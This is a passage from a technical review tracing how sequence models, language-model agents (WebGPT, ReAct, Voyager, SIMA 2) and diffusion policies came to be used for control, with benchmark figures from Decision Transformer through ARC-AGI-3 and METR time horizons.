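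| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

On nine datasets of simulated walking and running from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. CQL averaged 63.9 and behavior cloning about 47.

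Decision Transformer did especially well when rewards came late. In one task, an agent starts in a room where it can pick up a key, crosses an empty second room, and receives a reward at a door in the third room only if it has the key. After training on 10,000 random attempts, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL. CQL has to pass the value of the key back through every step between the key and the door, whereas the return-to-go already labels the first step with the final outcome.

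The transformer explains only part of this result. Cloning just the successful attempts reached 95.1% on the same task. Cloning the best 10% of the data also matched Decision Transformer on the D4RL datasets where Chen and colleagues compared them, averaging 56.7 against 56.1. On Atari, where data was scarce, cloning the best 10% did much worse, scoring 28.5 on Breakout against Decision Transformer's 267.5. Learning from weak attempts as well as good ones seems to help when there are few good ones. The history mattered too, since Decision Transformer's Breakout score fell to 73.9 when it was given only the current step.

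Earlier work anticipated parts of Decision Transformer, by the standard of naming both a kind of generative model and a use in control. Parisotto and colleagues argued in 2019 for wider use of transformers in reinforcement learning, but as an agent's memory, and Schmidhuber described return conditioning. Neither proposed training a text generator's architecture on recorded attempts as a replacement for reinforcement learning. The combination was clearly within reach by mid-2021, however, because another team at Berkeley published a closely related method in the same month as Decision Transformer.

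### Searching over predicted sequences

The other system, the Trajectory Transformer, is closer to a language model. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) represented each number in the state and action as one token by dividing its range into bins. Hopper, the simulated one-legged jumper, has 11 state numbers and 3 action numbers, so with the reward and the return-to-go each time step takes 16 tokens. The model predicts all of them, so it is both a policy and a world model, as in the joint distribution p(o′, a | o).

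Janner and colleagues chose actions with beam search, a procedure from machine translation and other language tasks. Beam search extends several candidate sequences at once and keeps only the most probable few after each token. For control, they instead ranked the candidates by predicted reward plus predicted return-to-go. As with other planners, the robot takes only the first action before the search starts again. Because the candidates come from the model, they tend to resemble recorded behavior, which limits the risk that the search exploits the model's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did.

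For a simulated humanoid, 100 predicted steps looked the same as real ones, while an older type of model became inaccurate after a few dozen. Performance depended heavily on how values were grouped into tokens. On one dataset of a running robot, the score rose from 40.8 with bins of equal width to 95.0 with bins that each held an equal share of the data. Choosing one action could take several seconds, which is too slow for most physical robots.

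On the nine D4RL datasets, the better version of the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9. Janner and colleagues list Decision Transformer at 74.7, as before, but CQL at 77.6, because they used results from a newer version of the datasets. Chen and colleagues had taken CQL's lower score from its original paper. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later ran Decision Transformer and CQL 20 times on each of 12 datasets and found 67.7 for Decision Transformer and 78.0 for CQL. So a plain sequence model was competitive with specialized methods on these tasks, which was remarkable, but it probably wasn't better.

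### When a high return was luck

Return conditioning has a flaw that neither more data nor a larger network can fix. Suppose that action A pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while action B always pays 5. The recorded attempts use each action half the time. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that a perfectly trained model follows Bayes' rule:

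p(a | R) = p(a) × p(R | a) / p(R)

An operator who wants the best result asks for a return of 10. Only A ever produced a return of 10, in 5% of all attempts, so the model chooses A with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The average return is then 1, whereas always choosing B would have averaged 5. Levine had warned about this risk-seeking behavior in 2018.

Asking for 5 would solve this case, but the operator may not know the right target, and sometimes no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which every attempt earns a reward of either 1 or 0. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10 of 100 records, and a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 90. Each action accounts for nine successes, so a model conditioned on success picks each one half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts. Always choosing the good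 action would succeed in 90%.

They also prove a limit on how far the average return can fall short of the target:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of records that reach the target, and H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1 point. With no randomness, the shortfall is zero if the target appears in the data. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 and only 10 steps, the limit on the shortfall is 12 points, which guarantees nothing because only 10 points are available.

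*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that the usual benchmarks hide this problem because Atari games and simulated running are almost deterministic. It introduces a gambling task in which one action always gives a reward of 1. Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 on this task, while CQL scored 1. Decision Transformer also did worse than CQL on the puzzle game 2048, but better on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random.

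The proposed fix, ESPER, sorts the recorded attempts into groups and replaces each attempt's return with its group's average. To make the groups reflect the agent's actions rather than its luck, ESPER trains two networks against each other, much as a GAN does. One learns to predict the next state with the help of the group label, and the other learns to assign labels that don't help with that prediction. In the example with A and B, the groups would average 1 and 5, and a request for 5 would produce B. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task and beat both other methods on the two games.

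### Combining parts of different attempts

Even without randomness, return conditioning can miss a good plan if no single recorded attempt contains all of it. Suppose one robot walks from the entrance of a maze to a crossing and then gets lost, and another starts elsewhere, passes the same crossing and reaches the exit. Q-learning assigns the crossing a high value based on the second attempt, and passes this value back to the steps that led there in the first. A return-conditioned model has no example of a successful attempt from the entrance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give evidence that such models cannot, in general, combine attempts this way, even with unlimited data.

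Results from AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, fit this argument. Janner and colleagues report that Decision Transformer had a success rate of zero on all four datasets from medium and large mazes, while an offline method that learns values reached 40% to 71%. When they used that method's value estimates to guide the Trajectory Transformer's search, success rose to between 60% and 100%, so sequence prediction was clearly useful there when combined with reinforcement learning.

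Most later fixes also bring back value estimates. For example, researchers have relabeled the recorded returns with Q-learning or added a second network that evaluates actions. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses Q-values to align the target return. These changes give up some of the simplicity that made the idea attractive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the need to combine fragments as a case where pure sequence modeling may not be enough. Decision Transformer was influential nonetheless, with more than 2,000 citations by June 2025, according to *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025).

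### Gato

Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer used a separate network for each task. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same 1.2 billion parameters.

The AI company DeepMind turned all of Gato's data into one kind of sequence. It numbered pieces of words from 0 to 31,999, sorted joint positions and motor commands into 1,024 bins numbered from 32,000 up, and split images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Gato learned to predict the next token only when it was text or an action, so it did not learn to predict what it would see. DeepMind usually told Gato which task to do by putting a recorded demonstration at the start of the sequence.

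Gato was trained by behavior cloning on a very large scale and did not condition on returns. It still depended on reinforcement learning, because most of its control data came from specialist agents trained that way. The team kept only attempts with at least 80% of the expert's return.

Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks. On the real arm, it stacked unfamiliar shapes about as well as a system trained only for stacking. However, it matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues expected a larger network to close some of this gap, but they had limited Gato's size so it could control the robot in real time.

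They also tested whether the tasks helped one another. They left four tasks out of the training data, pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different parts of the rest, and then trained each version further on a few demonstrations of a missing task:

- Balancing a pole: pretraining on everything worked best, followed by pretraining on similar control tasks. Text and images alone gave no benefit.
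- Assembling parts with a simulated arm: the order was the same, but pretraining on text and images alone made the results worse than no pretraining.
- Collecting apples in a 3D world: related tasks were enough to get close to the maximum score. Text and images also helped, possibly because the scenes look fairly natural.
- Boxing on Atari: the network with no pretraining seemed to do best.

The clearest success came from closely related data. In Gato's original training data, the robot only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After further training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network without the pretraining. Gato showed that one network could hold hundreds of skills, which was new at this scale, but it gave little evidence that training on text and conversation improved its control.

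### Pretraining on Wikipedia and on noise

Four months before Gato, a small experiment suggested that pretraining on text alone could help a model control movement. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, pretrained a network of Decision Transformer's size on Wikipedia articles, then trained it further on recordings of simulated robots. They also trained GPT-2, a larger language model from OpenAI, on the same recordings. The Wikipedia model averaged 78.3 on the nine D4RL datasets and GPT-2 averaged 80.1, compared with 74.7 without pretraining. Training on the recordings was also faster for the pretrained network, taking 43 minutes for one walking robot after pretraining on Wikipedia and more than three hours without it.

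Reid and colleagues transferred weights from a language model trained on encyclopedia text to control tasks, including making a one-legged robot hop. The transfer was surprising because the text contained no instructions for hopping. A similar network that had learned to generate images pixel by pixel averaged only 3.7, which suggested that the benefit was specific to language. The researchers foresaw a future in which "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL".

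*Pre-training with Synthetic Data* added the control that this claim needed. Its authors replaced the articles with meaningless sequences. In one version, a sequence moves between 100 symbols, and a randomly chosen table gives the probability of each symbol following each other one. In another, every symbol is independent of the rest, so there is nothing to learn about their order. The averages cover 12 datasets:

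| Pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Random table of transitions | 73.6 |
| Independent random symbols | 71.3 |

Noise helped at least as much as Wikipedia. Scores varied by about 5 points between runs, so the order of the last three rows matters less. A thousand training updates on sequences from the random table matched 80,000 on Wikipedia. Random data also raised the score of CQL, which uses a simpler kind of network, from 78.0 to about 84. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data* suggests that pretraining puts the network in a state from which further training runs more smoothly, and that useful features are unlikely to carry over.

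A gain from pretrained parameters therefore does not by itself show that knowledge has transferred from one field to another. Reusing the parameters raised the scores in Reid's experiment, but the articles' content probably had nothing to do with it. A forecaster who inferred from the result that language models understood movement would have correctly expected more parameter transfers, but for a bad reason.

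The experiment with noise leaves open the possibility that language pretraining can supply knowledge, because hopping and running require almost no facts about the world. Such facts can matter when a robot is asked for the blue mug with the chipped handle, or in the tasks that researchers later gave to the vision-language-action model RT-2. A test of whether knowledge carries over has to use something that appears in the pretraining text or pictures but not in the robot's own data, and compare the result with a network whose pretraining did not include it.

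## 2021 to 2026: text predictors as software and game agents

An agent needs much more knowledge of the world to use a web browser than to hop. To buy a nightstand with a nickel finish, for example, it has to know what a nightstand is, what to type into the search box and which product fits the request. The agents that OpenAI trained on web pages in 2016 had to learn such things by trial and error or from demonstrations. Language models had already learned many of them from text, but could only produce more text. From 2021, researchers connected these models to browsers with programs that turn the model's text into clicks and the resulting page into text.

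### WebGPT and its text browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a text-only web browser. At each step, the software shows the model a summary containing the question, part of the current web page and a few other details. The model replies with a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. The software carries out the command and writes a new summary, which is the model's only memory of earlier steps. After at most 100 commands, the model writes an answer based on the passages it quoted.

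GPT-3 could already interpret web pages, but it hadn't been trained to use the browsing commands. The team recorded about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained GPT-3 on them by behavior cloning, which makes WebGPT a weight transfer. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. The best system answered each question 64 times and kept the answer that the reward model rated highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

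Reinforcement learning with the same reward model helped less than picking the best of 64 attempts. People preferred the resulting model's answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 64. Nakano and colleagues suggest that picking from many attempts worked better because it let the system visit more websites and judge them with hindsight.

### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, did without the training. They put one to six worked examples into the prompt of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and left the parameters unchanged. This was a direct transfer. They also enlarged the set of possible actions A to

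Â = A ∪ L

where L is the set of all texts. A text from L, called a thought, changes nothing in the environment, but it stays in the prompt and so affects the model's next action. The model can use thoughts to divide a task into steps, record what it has found or change course after a failed search.

Here is an invented example in ReAct's format. The question is whether the Eiffel Tower or the Forth Bridge opened first. The search command returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, shortened here, and the finish command submits an answer.

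| Thought | Action | Text returned |
|---|---|---|
| I need the year in which each one opened. | search[Eiffel Tower] | "… opened in 1889 …" |
| The tower opened in 1889. Now I need the bridge. | search[Forth Bridge] | "… opened in 1890 …" |
| 1889 is before 1890. | finish[Eiffel Tower] | |

The model writes the first two columns and the software fills in the third. Different software could connect the same model to a shop, a game or a computer's command line.

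Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. On ALFWorld, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games and the average one in 57%. The best prompt without thoughts succeeded in 45%, and an imitation agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of chore succeeded in 37%. On WebShop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30% for prompting without thoughts and 29% for an agent trained by imitation and reinforcement learning. Human experts did so 60% of the time.

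Access to Wikipedia did not always help. On questions that require combining several articles, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, while PaLM reasoning from memory answered 29.4%. In a sample of failures, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the errors PaLM made from memory and none of ReAct's. But ReAct often failed because it reasoned badly, sometimes repeating the same thought and action in a loop, or because its searches returned no useful text.

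*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts explain ReAct's success. It attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the examples in the prompt closely resembling the task, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affect the results. This is a serious objection to the claim that ReAct made language models better at planning. It matters less for transfer, because a model with a few examples still did better than agents trained on thousands.

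### What training on checkable tasks added

WebGPT's training relied on people to compare answers. In programming and mathematics, software can often check answers instead, for example by running tests on code. This allows reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. The model attempts a task many times, producing thoughts and commands as in ReAct, and a program checks each result. Training then makes the tokens from successful attempts more likely.

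Pretraining makes it practical for agents to learn by trial and error. On some tasks, the 2016 web agents struggled to find any reward. A language model that succeeds in one attempt out of 100 will produce about ten successes to learn from in a thousand attempts. Its success rate after training therefore reflects what it learned from both text and practice, and doesn't show how much each contributed.

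*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how researchers first prompted GPT-3 to write out its reasoning, and how OpenAI later built the technique into o1, its first reasoning model. According to the foundation, reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but it warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to check.

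It matters to forecasters whether a skill came from pretraining or from targeted training. Pretraining can lead to a sudden direct transfer, but targeted training requires a lab to build practice tasks and a way to score them, which takes time and money and gives outsiders some warning. Game researchers have run the two tests that best tell these sources apart: one on a general model before it has practiced a type of task, and one on the trained model with tasks unlike those it practiced.

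### Learning Minecraft from unlabeled video

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way to fill in the actions missing from internet videos of Minecraft:

1. Paid players recorded 1,962 hours of play, including every key press and mouse movement.
2. The team used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), which infers the action at time t from the video frames before and after it.
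3. They collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet, kept about 70,000 hours of suitable footage, and had the model label the actions.
4. They trained a network with 0.5 billion parameters to predict each action from the current and earlier frames only, which is behavior cloning.

The second step needs relatively little data because inferring a past action is easier than predicting a future one. If an inventory menu appears on the screen, the player has probably just pressed the key that opens it, but predicting when someone will press it is much harder. The inverse dynamics model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses. In a later test, about 100 hours of labeled play gave most of the benefit, as with Dreamer 4. Baker and colleagues estimated that the labels needed would cost about $2,000.

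VPT borrowed the method of pretraining on a huge, messy collection of internet data from language modeling, though its network did not start from a language model. The resulting policy could chop down trees and craft simple items in Minecraft using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid human players.

The team then trained the policy further on videos of the early game and used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, rewarding it for the items needed along the way. Making the pickaxe usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, but each game lasted only 10.

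| Item obtained within 10 minutes | VPT | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

A network that started with random parameters never learned to collect logs reliably. Getting one log takes 60 consecutive steps of attacking a tree, and a player choosing actions at random has about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of doing that. Pretraining solved this exploration problem, but reinforcement learning still took 1.3 million games, or roughly 22 years of play, and needed a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. Without the penalty, the network forgot skills such as making a pickaxe before they became useful.

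### Voyager: learning without changing the model

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 suggests a task that suits the character's possessions and surroundings, then writes code to carry it out. If the code fails, the game returns a message, for example that the character needs two more planks, and GPT-4 revises the code. A separate GPT-4 prompt checks whether the task is complete. Voyager stores successful programs in a library with a description of each, so that later programs can reuse them. The agent learns by adding to this library, while GPT-4's parameters stay fixed. Robotics researchers had already used language models to select or program a robot's skills in SayCan and Code as Policies.

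In Minecraft, the language model agent Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language model agents tested. It made iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. Without its library of saved programs, it made no diamond tools. A version of ReAct adapted to Minecraft made no tools, not even wooden ones. When Voyager was moved to a new world with its library, it completed four unfamiliar tasks in every attempt.

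Voyager's results are not comparable with VPT's because VPT controlled the mouse and keyboard from the screen image, while Voyager received its position and inventory as text and relied on human-written software to handle the details of walking and digging. GPT-4 contributed planning, programming and knowledge of the game, but not motor control. This division of labor made it possible for the Voyager paper to appear two months after GPT-4's release.

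### SIMA 2 and the limits of pretraining

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) tested whether Google's Gemini models could also do the motor control. The models had to play 3D games from the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. Without special training, the small Flash-Lite model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model on 7.0%, despite considerable effort to find a good prompt.

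The team then trained Flash-Lite further on recorded gameplay, mixed with some of the kind of data originally used to train Gemini, and used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The resulting agent, SIMA 2, succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, its predecessor, and came close to human performance. Most of its skill in these games therefore depended on targeted training. The training also lowered the model's scores by 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test.

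Pretraining helped more in unfamiliar games. Neither SIMA agent had trained on Minecraft gameplay, but SIMA 2's base model, Gemini, had learned about the game from its general training data. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, while SIMA 1, which had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, completed tasks in two. SIMA 2 could also follow instructions in French, Mandarin or emoji, although all its gameplay instructions had been in English. These results are better evidence that knowledge carries over than the Wikipedia experiment, but the comparison with SIMA 1 is imperfect because the two agents also differ in other ways.

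The SIMA Team also trained SIMA 2 without a program to check the results. In ASKA, a Viking game that SIMA 2 had not trained on before, Gemini rated videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the rated attempts. Its average rating on a fixed set of tasks rose above 50, the threshold for success. Gemini produced the ratings for both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement could reflect behavior that Gemini overrates.

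### ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are simpler to control but come without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a few keys, and in some games can click on a cell. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't matter. For each completed level, the score is approximately

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a fairly efficient human needed and a is the number the model used. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more toward the total.

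At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, although people could solve every game. In the standard setup, scores then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The July score comes from The Decoder and the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November result in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

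Part of the early difficulty came from the software around the models. The standard setup discards a model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes in its reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the setup kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of cutting it off. With a similar setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Forecasts based only on the standard scores in July would have underestimated what the existing models could do.

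With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected before the launch that models would need to explore more than people even once they could solve the games. Astra's notes included a compact notation for objects, rules and planned moves, which served as a world model written in text.

It is less clear how much of this ability came from general training. The scores come from private games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to differ from the public ones, so the models could not have memorized the solutions. But a lab could generate many similar games and train on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard color code in its reasoning even though the prompt did not include it. The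 results show that a general model can master an unfamiliar game quickly, but not that it learned to do so by predicting text.

### How long a task can software agents complete?

METR, an independent evaluation organization, measures software agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each task and uses that time as the task's length, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

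In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 110 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress sped up without very large jumps.

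The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Forecasts of the horizon have looked more or less accurate depending on when they were checked. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is fairly close to the forecast, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

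An agent with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which may come from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks or from other parts of training.

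### Did anyone foresee this route?

When OpenAI announced Universe in 2016, it anticipated agents that use computers, but not that they would start as text predictors. That possibility was easier to see by 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and showed that people could give it new tasks "purely via text interaction with the model". ReAct later applied this ability to tasks with actions and feedback. The GPT-3 paper mostly tested language tasks, but in discussing the model's limitations, it suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions, and it listed reinforcement learning as a promising addition. This nearly meets the standard for an anticipation, since it connects a language model with acting on a user's behalf, though it gives no method for doing so.

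In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen made the broader argument that larger networks trained on more data would continue to gain new abilities. Readers who accepted this had reason to expect capable agents eventually, but they could not infer from it whether training on text, video or practice in games would produce them first.

By the end of 2022, researchers had published much of the approach behind later software agents. WebGPT had combined a pretrained language model, a browser and reinforcement learning, and Yao and colleagues had proposed training ReAct on many tasks and adding reinforcement learning to produce stronger agents. Baker and colleagues named computer use, such as navigating websites and booking flights, as a future application of VPT. They expected agents could learn it from unlabeled video, whereas OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent started from a language model.

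## 2022 to 2025: diffusion models in robot control

Language models output tokens from a fixed list, which suits an agent that types commands or presses keys. A robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, so researchers often rounded each motion to one of a fixed set of values, as in Gato, or predicted it by regression. Image generators produced continuous numbers, since a picture is a grid of brightness values, and by 2022 many of the best ones were diffusion models. Robotics researchers trained diffusion models to generate motions instead of images. By early 2023, a diffusion model could make a robot arm flip mugs and spread sauce on pizza dough. Researchers still disagree about why the method works so well.

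### Removing noise in steps

Diffusion models date from 2015 and became popular for images after a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel. Ho had earlier co-written GAIL, and Abbeel had worked on guided cost learning, so both already knew control well.

Training starts from a real example x₀, such as a photograph. The software picks a noise level k, adds random noise ε of that strength to every number in the example, and has a network ε_θ predict the noise. The loss is

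‖ε − ε_θ(x₀ + ε, k)‖²

To generate a new example, the software starts from pure noise and repeats the following step until k reaches zero:

x_{k−1} = α(x_k − γ ε_θ(x_k, k) + fresh noise)

The number γ sets how much of the predicted noise to remove, and α rescales the result. For control, x is a list of motions instead of pixels, and the network also receives the robot's observation o.

Suppose that a robot has to get past an obstacle at position 0. Half of the demonstrations pass it at −1 and half at +1. A regression policy that outputs a has an average squared error of

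½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

This is smallest at a = 0, so the robot hits the obstacle.

The diffusion model also trains on a squared error, but it receives a noisy action x along with the observation. If the noise has standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of the original action as tanh(x/σ²), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For x = 0.5, the estimate depends on the noise level:

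| Noise σ | Estimated action |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |

While the noise is strong, the action could have come from either side, so the model's estimate is close to the average, as in regression. As the noise falls, the estimate moves toward +1, whereas from x = −0.5 it would move toward −1. The random noise therefore determines the side, and about half of the samples end up on each.

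### Diffuser: generating a whole plan at once

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied diffusion to whole plans. Its system, Diffuser, represents a plan as an array with one column for each time step, containing the state and the action. Janner's earlier Trajectory Transformer predicted plans in chronological order. Diffuser instead removes noise from all the columns together, because a good next step depends on where the robot needs to be later.

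Diffuser has two ways to steer a plan. To reach a goal, the software fixes the first and last states after every denoising step and lets the model fill in the rest, as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. To get a high reward, it uses a second network that predicts the total reward J of a plan. The gradient ∇J shows how to change each number in the plan to raise the prediction, and each denoising step moves the plan a little in that direction:

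μ → μ + αΣ∇J(μ)

Here μ is the mean plan the model would predict at this step without steering, Σ is the amount of noise, and α now sets the strength of the steering. Image researchers had used the same technique in 2021 to generate pictures of a requested kind of object. In control, it amounts to conditioning on success, as Levine described in 2018.

The table compares Diffuser with the best other method that Janner and colleagues list for each test. A score of 100 matches the performance of a reference expert in the mazes and on D4RL, and is a perfect result in block stacking.

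| Test | Best other method | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, same goal every time | 47.0 | 119.5 |
| Mazes, new goal every time | 21.5 | 129.4 |
| Block stacking | 8.1 | 54.4 |
| D4RL walking and running | 78.9 | 77.5 |

Diffuser did best when the goal changed or lay hundreds of steps away. In the mazes with changing goals, the next-best method was a conventional planner that knew the simulator's exact physics, so accurate prediction was not enough to find a path. Diffuser could also join parts of different recordings, which Decision Transformer struggled to do. After training only on straight paths, Diffuser produced V-shaped ones by switching between paths where they crossed. On the D4RL benchmark, it was about as good as existing methods.

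When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only to predict outcomes for a conventional planner, the combination did no better than random. Diffuser's advantage therefore seems to come from generating the plan and the prediction together. Its main drawback was speed, because replanning after every action meant running the whole denoising process each time. Starting from the previous plan with a little noise added cut the denoising to a tenth, with only a small loss in performance.

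Janner and colleagues knew of no earlier use of diffusion models in decision-making, and *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024), a review, also lists Diffuser as the first for planning. Diffuser appeared about two years after the 2020 image paper. Yilun Du, one of its creators, had already published related work on planning with energy-based models in 2019.

### Energy functions as policies

An energy-based model gives each possible output a number, called its energy, which is low for likely outputs. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, used one as a robot policy. The network computes an energy E(o,a) for an observation and a proposed action, and the software searches for the action with the lowest energy. The corresponding probability is

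p(a|o) = exp(−E(o,a)) / Z(o)

In the obstacle example, the energy can be low at −1 and +1 but high at 0, so the search ends on one side.

On a real robot, this policy beat regression on all four tasks. It averaged 83.3% at pushing a block into a slot with 1 mm of clearance, compared with 6.7% for regression. For sorting eight blocks by color, the scores were 48.3% and 19.6%. Florence and colleagues attributed the gains partly to how the policy handles sudden changes in the right action, as when the robot has to stop pushing once the block is in place. A regression network tends to smooth over such changes, even when each situation has only one correct action.

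The difficulty lies in Z(o), which sums over every possible action. Training has to estimate it from a sample of wrong actions, and a poor sample makes training unstable. Diffusion avoids the problem because the network learns the direction in which an action becomes more probable:

∇ₐ log p(a|o) = −∇ₐ E(o,a)

Z(o) drops out of this gradient because it does not depend on the action. The predicted noise estimates the gradient, up to sign and scale.

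### Diffusion Policy

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used diffusion to generate a robot's actions directly from camera images. Diffuser generates future states along with actions, but Diffusion Policy generates only a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, conditioned on the robot's observations. This saves time because the part of the network that processes the images runs once per chunk instead of once per denoising step. Generating a chunk took 0.1 seconds on an ordinary graphics card with 10 denoising steps instead of the 100 used in training.

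In most tasks, the policy receives the last two observations and generates a chunk of 16 actions. The robot carries out eight of them, then the policy generates a new chunk. If the policy chose each action separately, it could switch back and forth between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, making the arm jitter. Chunks also help with pauses. A person filling a ladle with sauce holds it still for a while, and a policy that copies single actions can learn to stay still forever.

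Chi and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy on 15 tasks from simulation and the real world. Their baselines were Implicit Behavioral Cloning, a recurrent network called LSTM-GMM that outputs a mixture of bell curves, and Behavior Transformer, which picks a cluster of similar actions and then adjusts the choice. These are the success rates on a real arm:

| Task | Best baseline tested | Diffusion Policy |
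|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 20% | 95% |
| Flip a mug and turn its handle | 0% | 90% |
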